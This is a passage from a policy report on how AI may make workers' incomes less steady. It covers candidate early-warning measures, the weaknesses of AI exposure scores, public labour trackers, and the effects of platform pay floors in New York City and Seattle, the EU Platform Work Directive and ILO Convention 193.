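where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most the system can handle in a year and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 100,000 and ρ is 1. With 50,000 people waiting, about 39,000 finish within a year. With 300,000 waiting, about 95,000 do. Six times as many people need retraining, and fewer than two and a half times as many get through. Those who do finish arrive in a wave, which temporarily lowers wages in the jobs they move into.

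In Levy Yeyati's calibrated version, adoption takes either 14.6 years or 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. The faster path raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%. AI would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2% to make up for the loss of welfare. The main danger in this model is permanent loss. Levy Yeyati also cites Beraja and Zorzi, who show that automation can happen too fast when displaced workers are slow to find new jobs and can't borrow in the meantime.

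Other models explain why job losses might come before pay cuts. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, assume that employers find it hard to cut wages in cash terms. In their model, when AI reduces the demand for labour, unemployment rises unless the central bank cuts interest rates or otherwise supports spending. This would fit the ADP records, in which employment has changed much more than base pay. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, estimate that employment could eventually fall by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. With some plausible settings, their model also produces recurring cycles, so some workers could face repeated unemployment as well as a lower chance of having a job.

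Risk can also change what people do before any income falls. In Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, young people choose careers without knowing how AI will affect each one. They judge a career by

value = expected log wage − (ρ / 2) × variance of the log wage

where ρ measures how much they dislike risk. With ρ at 2, Palazzo's choice, a standard deviation of 20% is as unattractive as a 4% pay cut. People therefore avoid the most uncertain careers, and employment in the most uncertain one falls by as much as 7%. Because fewer people enter, employers have to pay more, and expected wages rise. A higher average wage in an exposed occupation could therefore be a sign that people think it risky. The uncertainty here is about what a career will pay in the long run, though, and a worker could face it while earning exactly the same amount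 every month.

In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (2026), workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the year ahead. Models with uninsured risk usually predict that people will save more when their future income becomes less certain. The survey casts doubt on whether policymakers could use a rise in saving as another early signal.

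Cooper, Chapleau and Hagler, who analysed the answers to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), had thought worried workers might plan to save more. They suggest that some of these workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be. If so, the people most worried about AI would also have the least set aside for a bad month. The survey asked about expectations, so bank records would be needed to show whether these workers did save less.

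## Which measures would warn policymakers early?

An early-warning indicator is a statistic that moves before serious harm is visible in jobs, wages or poverty figures. Income volatility is one candidate, though nobody has yet measured whether it rises before average pay falls. Hiring, benefit claims, bank balances and loan payments are others. A useful indicator has to pass five tests:

- It moves before people suffer the harm.
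- The data arrive while there is still time to act.
- It covers the people most at risk.
- Analysts can tie a change in it to AI.
- It gives few false alarms.

It is hard to build a measure that covers all workers exposed to AI. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025) used a 2023 government survey to estimate that 30.6 million Americans worked in occupations highly exposed to AI. A fifth of them had household incomes below 80% of their area's median, and 11.6% of those lower-income workers were self-employed. These self-employed workers, about 700,000 people, have few resources, mostly don't appear on an employer's payroll, and usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

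### Pay changes in ordinary jobs

The simplest measure of volatility for an occupation is the median absolute monthly change in its workers' pay, calculated with the symmetric formula from the first section. Comparing the result with the same month a year earlier would remove most seasonal effects. Payroll companies and tax authorities hold the data. British employers report each payslip to the tax authority, so officials there could in principle publish the figure within weeks. Research has been much slower. The British and American studies described earlier both came out in 2025, using data that ended in 2019 and 2023.

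This measure would rise early if employers varied people's hours before cutting jobs, but a hiring freeze would not affect it. It can even fall when employers lay people off. Suppose five people in an occupation have monthly changes of 2%, 3%, 9%, 12% and 15%, so the median is 9%. If the two with the least regular hours lose their jobs, the median drops to 3%.

Counting only large falls gives a measure closer to hardship:

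share of large falls = months in which a worker's pay is more than 30% below the month before ÷ all months

In the American payroll data, hourly workers' pay changed by 21% or more in a quarter of months, and about half of all changes were cuts. Cuts of more than 30% therefore probably occur in fewer than one month in eight, so an increase in their frequency would be easier to notice than a small shift in the median.

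Bonuses are the main source of false alarms. A worker who earns $3,000 a month and gets a $3,000 bonus in December has a 50% fall in pay in January. Comparing each month with the median of the previous three months solves this, because the median of October, November and December is still $3,000.

Layoffs cause the largest falls in income, but a payroll company's records can't distinguish them from moves to an employer that uses another payroll company. Researchers can usually tell the two apart in tax records, which cover every employer. However, someone who leaves to become self-employed may still look like someone who has lost a job.

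### Income falls compared with savings

Whether a fall in income matters depends on how much money the household has. A simple measure is

shortfall ratio = (usual monthly spending − this month's income) ÷ money in the bank at the start of the month

A ratio above 1 means the household can't cover its usual spending without borrowing or selling something. Banks could calculate this every month, and the ratio would pass 1 before a missed payment appeared on the household's credit record.

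Bank records have large gaps. People with accounts at two banks look poorer than they are, and a transfer to a savings account at another bank looks like a loss of liquidity. Pay that platforms put on their own debit cards may never reach the worker's bank account. Bank records are also hard to link to AI, since a pay deposit usually identifies the employer but not the worker's occupation.

### Measures for platform workers

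For drivers and couriers, utilisation and pay per logged-in hour are worth tracking together. Platforms could publish both within days. Outsiders have to wait for data from companies such as Gridwise or for drivers to request their files. The Oxford study of Uber drivers came out in 2025, two years after the pay change it examined.

Utilisation is likely to be a better early signal than hourly pay. When Uber changed its fares in American cities, drivers' hourly earnings moved at first but returned to about their old level within eight weeks. An analyst who looked only at hourly pay after that would have missed the lasting change in utilisation. Both ratios leave out drivers who quit, so reports should also include the number of active drivers.

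Drivers who use two apps at once make utilisation look lower than it is. Someone who logs in to both Uber and Lyft for 40 hours and spends 12 hours on paid jobs for each has a true utilisation of 60%, but each company's records show 30%. If more drivers started to use two apps, measured utilisation would fall even if drivers spent no longer waiting for jobs. A recruitment drive or the arrival of robotaxis would also lower it. The comparison described earlier, with cities where robotaxis arrive later, would help distinguish these causes.

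Another option is to measure how well a model predicts pay. An analyst fits the model to past records, predicts the next period and calculates

prediction error = average of |actual pay − predicted pay| ÷ average actual pay

Forecast error measures predictability more directly than volatility does, because pay that swings in a regular pattern produces little error. The most useful version would predict a worker's total pay for the coming week from what the worker knew beforehand.

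The Oxford models predicted well again once they had data from Uber's new pay system, so a lasting pay cut would raise prediction error for only a short time. A pay cut that the company announced in advance would cause no error if the model took the announcement into account. A change in how a company keeps its records can also raise the error without any change in pay, as may have happened at Uber.

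### Hiring and unemployment claims

The hiring rate is the number of people hired in a month divided by the number employed at the start of that month. It best matches what has happened so far, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much more change in employment than in pay. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, because employers never made those hires.

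A hiring freeze immediately harms people looking for their first job. It is an early warning only for people who already have jobs, and only if layoffs follow. Employers also freeze hiring when interest rates rise or after they have hired too many people, so a drop in the hiring rate is often a false alarm about AI.

Unemployment insurance claims arrive faster than almost any other official figure. The usual measure is

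exposed share = new claims from highly exposed occupations ÷ all new claims

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with California's employment department to calculate this in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. People who file a claim choose their last occupation from a list, and the researchers call an occupation highly exposed if its exposure score is in the top 25%. Their report of 25 June included claims up to 30 May.

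The exposed share rose from 27.8% in 2017–19 to 30.3% in 2023–25, which the researchers do not consider statistically significant. Some groups look worse than the state as a whole. Claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

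To check that the tracker works, Hyman and colleagues examined six large employers that had announced AI-driven mass layoffs. Before the layoffs, staff at the six employers filed a combined total of about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the people affected had filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that layoffs quickly lead to claims, but weaker evidence that the tracker can identify AI as the cause, because the researchers found the employers on a list of technology layoffs. A software company that cut staff for any reason would produce claims mostly from highly exposed occupations.

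Small effects can also disappear in the state total. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three-month average of unemployment claims from workers highly exposed to AI fell by about 2,300 in September, to 49,900 a month. After seasonal adjustment, claims rose modestly from the month before. A rise of 2,300 in the three-month average would take about 6,900 extra claims over the quarter, or nearly 12,000 layoffs if 58% of laid-off workers claim. An analyst could easily mistake that rise for normal movement.

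Claims data leave out platform workers and other self-employed people, anyone who doesn't file, people who find new work quickly, and young people who haven't worked long enough to qualify. The last group matters most because young workers in exposed occupations have had the clearest fall in employment, but their claims have not risen disproportionately in the California data.

### Household surveys and missed payments

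Surveys can reach the people whom payroll and claims data leave out, including freelancers and graduates who have never had a job. They can also ask whether income varied and why. A typical measure is

share with varying income = adults who say their income changed from month to month ÷ all adults surveyed

The Federal Reserve asked this in October 2025 and published the answer in May 2026. Monthly employment surveys are faster, but they reach few people in each occupation. Suppose a survey covers 60,000 workers spread evenly over 800 occupations, or 75 in each. If 4% are unemployed, the average is three per occupation, but the count in any one occupation would often be one or five by chance.

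Missed loan payments are the last of the candidate measures to change. They are usually measured as the share of loan accounts at least 30 days overdue. Most households use up their savings and other credit before they miss a payment, and lenders in the United States generally wait 30 days before reporting a late payment to credit agencies. The measure excludes people without loans, and higher prices or interest rates can cause missed payments as easily as a pay cut can. It is valuable for confirming that an earlier signal reflected hardship.

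### How the candidates compare

| Measure | Moves before the harm? | Delay | Main gaps | Link to AI | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median monthly pay change | Only if employers vary hours before cutting jobs | Weeks, if anyone published it | Contractors, people never hired | Through occupation | Seasons, changes in who has a job |
| Share of pay falls above 30% | No, at the same time | Weeks, if anyone published it | Contractors, people never hired | Through occupation | Bonuses, unpaid leave |
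| Shortfall compared with savings | Yes, before missed bills | Weeks, if banks published it | Second accounts, platform debit cards | Weak | Transfers between accounts |
| Utilisation and pay per logged-in hour | Probably, for drivers | Days for platforms, months for outsiders | Drivers who quit | By comparing cities | Recruitment drives, use of two apps |
| Error in predicting pay | When pay rules change | Months | New workers, announced cuts | Weak | Changes in record-keeping |
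| Hiring rate | Yes for current staff, no for job seekers | One to two months | Freelancers | Through occupation and age | Interest rates, earlier overhiring |
| Unemployment claims by occupation | After the layoff, before a long spell without work | Under a month | Self-employed and young people, non-claimants | Through occupation | Slumps in one industry |
| Household surveys | Usually after | Weeks to seven months | Few people per occupation | Can ask directly | Small samples |
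| Missed loan payments | After | At least a month after the missed payment | People without loans | Weak | Prices, interest rates |

None of the nine measures passes all five tests. Utilisation is the most promising for drivers, and hiring is the most promising for employees. The shortfall ratio comes closest to showing who needs help. Nobody regularly publishes the measures that would best capture volatility.

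### Three measures applied to Workers A, B and C

In the first section, Worker A earns a steady $3,000 a month, Worker B alternates between $2,000 and $4,000, and Worker C earns $3,000 until July, when the pay drops permanently to $2,000. Suppose each usually spends $3,000 a month and starts the year with $1,000 in the bank.

| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute monthly change (symmetric) | 0% | 67% | 0% |
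| Share of monthly changes that are falls above 30% | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Shortfall ratio in July | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall in August | None | None | $1,000, with no savings left |

The median never shows C's pay cut. A count of large falls shows it in July but gives B five times as much weight as C. A figure for the latest twelve months would no longer include C's fall the following July, although C would still be earning $1,000 a month less than before the cut.

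B and C have the same shortfall ratio in July, and C's trouble becomes clear in August. That timing depends on C's savings. With $6,000 in the bank instead of $1,000, C could cover the gap through December and would run short in January, six months after the cut. With savings of $900, B would be $100 short in January, even though B's average income hadn't changed.

None of the three would appear in unemployment claims, because they all keep their jobs. Officials also could not tell from these figures whether AI had anything to do with C's loss.

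### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good statistical test produces mostly false alarms when few occupations are affected. Suppose AI is harming workers in 20 of 800 occupations. A test with 80% power detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a 5% error rate means that it also flags 5% of the occupations where nothing has happened. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 affected occupations and 39 of the other 780. Only 16 of the 55 alarms, or 29%, are true. In general,

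share of alarms that are true = (power × affected) ÷ (power × affected + error rate × unaffected)

The table shows what happens when the test or the number of affected occupations changes. The percentages use unrounded counts.

| Test | Affected occupations flagged | Other occupations flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 affected, 5% error rate | 16 of 20 | 39 | 29% |
| 20 affected, 1% error rate | 11 of 20 | 8 | 59% |
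| 20 affected, flagged at 5% two months running | 13 of 20 | 2 | 87% |
| 200 affected, 5% error rate | 160 of 200 | 30 | 84% |

The second row assumes that the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Its stricter test detects about 56% of the affected occupations, down from 80%. Requiring two alarms in a row looks much better, but the calculation assumes that one month's errors are unrelated to the next month's. Real disturbances last, so if a rise in interest rates weakens an occupation in March, the occupation will probably still be weak in April and trigger the alarm in both months.

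In the last row, AI has already harmed a quarter of all occupations, and most alarms are correct. The same test is therefore least reliable early on, when a warning would be most useful.

Repeating a test every month further increases the risk of false alarms. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent monthly results, an unaffected occupation has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That would mean false alarms in about 360 of the 780 occupations.

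Analysts can avoid testing 800 occupations separately by combining them into a few large groups, but severe job losses in a small number of occupations can then barely change a group's total. If the 20 affected occupations each lose 10% of their jobs and belong to a group of 200 equally large ones, the group loses 1%.

Very recent data can also cause false alarms because they are incomplete. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to measure how long graduates took to find a first job. Before ChatGPT, graduates who went into highly exposed jobs found them faster than their peers found other work. This seemed to reverse for the 2023 and 2024 graduates, but the researchers had followed them for less time. When they counted only jobs that started within a year of graduation for every cohort, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work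 faster than their peers.

### Was it AI?

A true alarm means that something has changed in an occupation, and the cause may not be AI. The same study tests this with a monthly federal report in which each state counts the people on unemployment benefits by their last occupation. Dividing by the number employed in that occupation gives unemployment risk:

unemployment risk = people claiming benefits from an occupation ÷ people employed in it

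This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to close in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and it disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. After the release, risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

American interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, and the gap between the two groups followed them closely. When the researchers ignored interest rates, they found what seemed to be a large, highly significant harmful effect on exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer significant once they let rising rates affect exposed occupations differently. Policymakers using an early-warning system that treated November 2022 as the start of AI's influence would have blamed AI for damage that had begun earlier.

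The researchers list other possible causes, including the end of a pandemic hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ. They also consider whether earlier AI tools could explain the timing. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, was released to the public in June 2022, but it is unlikely to have affected office administrators and lawyers, whose risk also rose.

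This is good evidence that exposed jobs had problems before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. The federal report sorts people into only 22 broad occupation groups, which would dilute losses in any one job. It also leaves out graduates who have never worked, the group whose employment has fallen most in the payroll data. The widening employment gap for young workers also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. Claims and payrolls may measure different harms, since an employer that stops hiring creates few new claimants.

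According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the February 2026 version of the "Canaries" paper accepted that economic conditions probably explained the declines before 2024 more than AI did. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what has happened since.

### What exposure scores measure

Most attempts to link a labor-market change to AI compare occupations with high and low exposure scores. The usual score is based on which tasks a language model could speed up, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes it as a measure of what was technically feasible in early 2023. The score doesn't measure whether employers use AI, and AI has improved greatly since then.

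The scores also depend on which AI model assigns them. Yin and colleagues found that average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across three models, a 3.6-fold difference, and that on some comparisons the models agreed on as few as 57% of tasks. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

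A policymaker could reach a different conclusion about AI and jobs by changing only the AI model used to rate exposure. In Yin and colleagues' estimates for American counties, the effect of AI exposure on jobs ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant across models. They recommend that researchers report results from several models. They also consider the method circular, because it uses AI to assess AI's own reach.

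Newer scores may be more consistent. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked three recent models how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 tasks by letting it practise and rewarding success. The occupation scores from their main model had correlations of 0.971 and 0.965 with those from the other two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of this agreement arises because about 44% of tasks need physical work and automatically score zero. The correlations for individual tasks were still high, at 0.87 to 0.90.

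Agreement between models doesn't make a score correct, though, and this index measures something different. Power plant operators score high on it and low on the usual measure. If AI began to affect them, a tracker built on the usual measure would count their losses in its comparison group and so understate AI's effect.

Other researchers measure exposure by what people ask chatbots to do. This reflects actual use, but chatbot users are not typical workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American employment. When they adjusted the scores to match the workforce, the estimated effects on employment shrank by 42% to 93%. A hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme based on the unadjusted scores would spend 39% of its money on occupations that are not exposed according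 to the adjusted scores.

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) finds a more basic problem, which is that two of the most cited scores largely measure how much thinking a job involves. As a result, anything that particularly hurts office work, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, will look like an effect of AI. More accurate scoring wouldn't solve this. Researchers would need to know which employers adopted AI and when, so they could compare the same occupation at firms that have and haven't adopted it.

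### What the AI labour trackers publish

Several organisations now publish regular figures on AI and jobs. California's tracker, described in the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, shows the number of claims, their share and their average exposure, broken down by age, education, industry and region. It does not cover the pay of people who still have jobs.

The Canaries Dashboard, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same 25,000 firms over five years. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where, judging by Claude usage, people have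 AI do whole tasks rather than mostly working alongside it. This links the decline to AI more closely than exposure alone does, but it relies on the kind of usage data that Yin and Ogut criticise.

Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment grew 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed over the year to July 2026. The dashboard leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five-year period it covers, so it would miss jobs at new AI companies and jobs lost when businesses failed.

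The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also runs a Takeoff Tracker, which follows 12 national statistics for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two with strong evidence is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which has been rising for a long time. A third project collects surveys of AI use.

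The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the result as broad stability. A worker whose hours start to fluctuate stays in the same occupation, so this measure could not detect a rise in volatility.

Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that participants at a Brussels workshop chose four priorities for tracking: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms organise their staff, and workers' share of national income. Goodger and Wierzbicka call for a dedicated European Commission unit to publish live dashboards and for rules giving researchers access to AI companies' usage data.

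None of these trackers publishes a measure of income volatility, and the Brussels list doesn't include one. ADP runs payroll for about one in six American workers, so it could already use the payroll data behind the dashboard to calculate the median monthly change in pay and the share of large falls by occupation. To be useful, the figures would have to include part-time staff, overtime, bonuses and commission. Platform workers would still be missing unless the platforms released their own records or a law required them to.

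## What happens when governments regulate platform pay and demand data on it?

The most common government rule on platform pay is a pay floor, a legal minimum per hour, per job or per unit of time and distance. Weekly earnings depend on pay per engaged hour, hours worked and the share of those hours spent engaged, and a floor directly sets a minimum only for the first. Workers can still lose hours or spend more of them waiting, and floors in New York City and Seattle changed both hours and waiting time.

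### New York City's formula for drivers

New York City introduced a pay floor for drivers on the largest ride-hail apps, now Uber and Lyft, in February 2019. A study had found that 85% of them earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to a presentation by the city's regulator, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025). The commission sets the floor for each trip but designs it to cover waiting time as well:

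minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate ÷ distance utilisation) + (minutes × minute rate ÷ time utilisation)

Utilisation here is the citywide share of drivers' miles, or of their logged-in time, with a passenger in the car. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers log in for two million hours in total and carry passengers for one million. Utilisation is 50%, so a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay the driver $40. At the rates in the notice, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes must pay at least $29.07.

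Because the formula uses a citywide average, it doesn't protect a driver who has a slow week. A driver who logs in for 40 hours, makes only trips like that one and has passengers 53.3% of the time, as the formula assumes, earns about $1,240. With passengers only 45% of the time, the same driver earns about $1,047, or 16% less, even though every trip pays the legal minimum.

Until 2025 the formula also gave companies a reason to keep drivers off their apps. Each January the commission calculated utilisation for the previous year. If utilisation was at least 53%, it divided the basic rates by 58%. If utilisation was lower, it divided them by the actual figure, which raised pay.

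In the commission's example, utilisation of 50% would have triggered the higher rate. But if the companies shut drivers out for 150,000 of the million hours they spend without a passenger, logged-in time falls to 1.85 million hours and utilisation rises to 54%. The minimum for the $20 trip is then $34.48 instead of $40, so the companies can pay drivers 14% less for the same number of rides.

Uber and Lyft restricted drivers' access to their apps in 2019 and again in 2024. The commission says they kept taking on new drivers without enough trips for them, then logged people off unpredictably mid-shift. According to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*, this made drivers look busier on paper. A rule meant to raise pay therefore made some drivers' incomes less predictable, though the commission's notice does not estimate how much their weekly earnings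 varied.

In 2025 the commission stopped adjusting utilisation automatically and based its new figures on a year without lockouts. It also made drivers' hours more predictable, though not their earnings. A company must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before blocking their access to the app on a particular day, much as the city's shops must tell staff their shifts in advance. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, with exceptions such as misconduct. Each breach carries a $500 fine.

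Uber and Lyft opposed the changes. Lyft argued that higher pay rates would reduce demand for rides, leave too many drivers and ultimately lower their pay. The commission replied that it had heard similar warnings for almost seven years and had not seen sufficient evidence for them.

### New York's hourly floor for couriers

The city sets a separate hourly minimum for restaurant couriers, which it began enforcing in December 2023. In July 2026 the minimum was $22.13 before tips, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*.

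The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reports that couriers' average hourly earnings, including tips, have risen 161%, from $10.48 to $27.32, since the city began enforcing its pay floor. The city has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the floor from other changes, but the rise is far too large to be explained by ordinary wage growth over less than three years.

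Earnings would have risen further if tips had not fallen. In the week that enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to a screen that customers saw after delivery. Average tips fell from $3.66 per delivery in November 2023 to $1.18 in January 2026. The city then required apps to offer a tip of at least 10% at or before checkout, and the average rose to $2.29 in four weeks.

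An hourly floor also gives apps a reason to reduce waiting. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022) predicted that couriers would go from 1.6 to 2.5 deliveries an hour. The department's figures show that couriers' total waiting time fell from 912,000 hours a week in early 2023 to 560,000 a year later, while time on deliveries rose from 787,000 hours to 908,000. Utilisation, the share of time spent on deliveries, therefore rose from 46% to 62%.

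Apps achieved this partly by limiting who could work. *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026), by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, reports that the apps capped the number of couriers active at one time and that Uber Eats' waiting list in the city once exceeded 27,000 people. The number of active couriers fell from 87,000 to a low of 59,000, according to a summary by the group (2026).

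The group has an interest in opposing pay floors, but its counts of active couriers come from the city's own data. Those counts are compatible with the rise in hourly earnings, because the hourly average covers people who could log in and leaves out those on a waiting list, who earned nothing from that app.

Nobody has published a measure of how steady couriers' incomes have been since the change. The city's data show only general trends, without figures for each worker (Streetsblog NYC, 2024). A pay floor probably makes earnings steadier for couriers with regular access to the app, because it supports their pay in slow hours. Couriers who can get onto the app only on some days might have less steady incomes than before.

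### Seattle's floor for each delivery

Seattle's law, in force since January 2024, requires minimum pay for each delivery but not for the time between deliveries. Apps must pay $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that is more. The minimum before tips is $11.76 for a 20-minute, four-mile delivery and $5 for a six-minute, one-mile delivery.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) studied the effects using Gridwise's records of individual deliveries on several apps from August 2023 to July 2024. It compared 377 couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington State, all of whom had done more than about 20 deliveries a month before the law. It subtracted the change among the other couriers from the change among the Seattle couriers, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

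| Seattle couriers | Monthly average before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and later adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries a month | 106 | −26% |
| Total earnings a month | $1,072 | No clear change after the first month |

Pay per delivery rose by 34% and the number of deliveries fell by 26%, so the two effects roughly cancelled out (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99). Monthly earnings rose in the first month, before the number of deliveries had fallen much, and then returned to their old level.

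This resembles what happened when Uber raised its fares in American cities. Seattle couriers' utilisation fell by 11 percentage points, and they waited about five minutes longer and drove further between deliveries. They didn't clearly work fewer hours, although the estimates are imprecise. Within three months, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers.

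The title of a magazine article by the same researchers, *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired* (Garin, Kovak and An, 2026), overstates these results. The estimated effect on monthly earnings is zero, though extra driving probably raised couriers' costs. Less active couriers got about the same increase per delivery without losing deliveries. Their monthly earnings may have risen by about 30%, but from only about $60, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

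The results are limited because Gridwise covers only about 10% of platform drivers in the state and the data end six months after the law took effect. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped customers in Seattle from tipping at checkout. An and colleagues suggest that the companies may have done this to turn drivers against the law, in which case tips might recover if the companies came to accept it.

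### Why the two floors had different effects

In An and colleagues' model, a pay floor per delivery raises couriers' earnings only if there is some barrier to new couriers joining and demand is not too sensitive to price. The second condition means that a 10% rise in the cost of a delivery reduces deliveries by less than 10%.

New York seems to have met both conditions. Apps limited the number of couriers, and customers ordered 700,000 more deliveries a week in 2026 than in December 2023. The evidence on ride-hailing is similar. An and colleagues cite a study of New York's driver floor which implies that a 10% higher fare reduced trips by about 7%. Seattle had no barrier to entry, and the apps had little reason to create one, because waiting couriers cost them nothing.

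Neither city's evidence shows whether a pay floor makes a worker's income steadier. An and colleagues examined ten sets of outcomes, including earnings, hours and waiting times, but not how much a courier's earnings varied from month to month. They had records of the same couriers over time, so they could have calculated this variation.

Their averages suggest opposite effects on how steady couriers' income is. Tips, which depend on the customer, fell from about half of couriers' pay to about a quarter, which should make pay per delivery more predictable. But fewer deliveries would make monthly income less steady. By the earlier formula for jobs that arrive at random, a fall from 106 to 78 deliveries a month raises the standard deviation of income from 9.7% to 11.3% of the average.

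A pay floor might affect freelancers differently. An and colleagues describe an experiment by John Horton, who randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to some job posts on an online labour market. Clients hired more selectively, and shorter hours offset most of the rise in hourly pay. Such a rule would probably make it harder for beginners to win a first contract.

### What the European Union requires

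The EU's Platform Work Directive sets no pay floor of its own. It regulates the software that manages workers and the legal status of the people it manages. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, who both work for Human Rights Watch, describe its main requirements:

- If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the company proves otherwise.
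- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.
- Only a human being can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they change their systems.

Because the directive covers pricing decisions, platforms that use dynamic pay have to tell workers about it, but they can still change rates every few minutes. The rule requiring a human decision protects workers from losing all their income to a software error, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary fall in pay. Consultation could at least warn drivers of a change like Uber's 2023 switch to dynamic pricing in Britain.

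The presumption of employment may do more to stabilize workers' income than the rules on software. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, and in many countries their employers report their pay to the tax authority every month, so platform workers reclassified as employees would appear in ordinary pay statistics. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as self-employed.

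Most workers will have to wait, because only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a whistle-blower directive.

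Regulators already have some power over automated decisions. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The international convention

The International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the convention requires platforms to pay workers on time and give them clear information about pay and deductions. Platform workers who are employees must receive at least the minimum wage, not counting tips. For other platform workers, governments need only consider whether a minimum should apply.

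The convention also requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that affect their work. If a significant decision harms them, such as a refusal to pay or the closing of an account, workers can ask for a written explanation and a review with human involvement. A driver could use this right to challenge a missing payment, but it is less clear that a series of slightly lower offers would count as a significant decision.

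Simet and Bacciarelli were still calling on governments to ratify the convention on 1 December, so it probably binds few countries, if any. The negotiators also planned a more detailed recommendation to accompany it but ran out of time.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado's legislature passed HB26-1210, the most direct American attempt to restrict personalised pay. The bill would have banned companies from setting an individual's wage with an algorithm that draws substantially on surveillance data, such as a worker's personal characteristics or online behaviour. It would still have let companies vary pay by seniority or tasks, provided they told workers what data they used and how.

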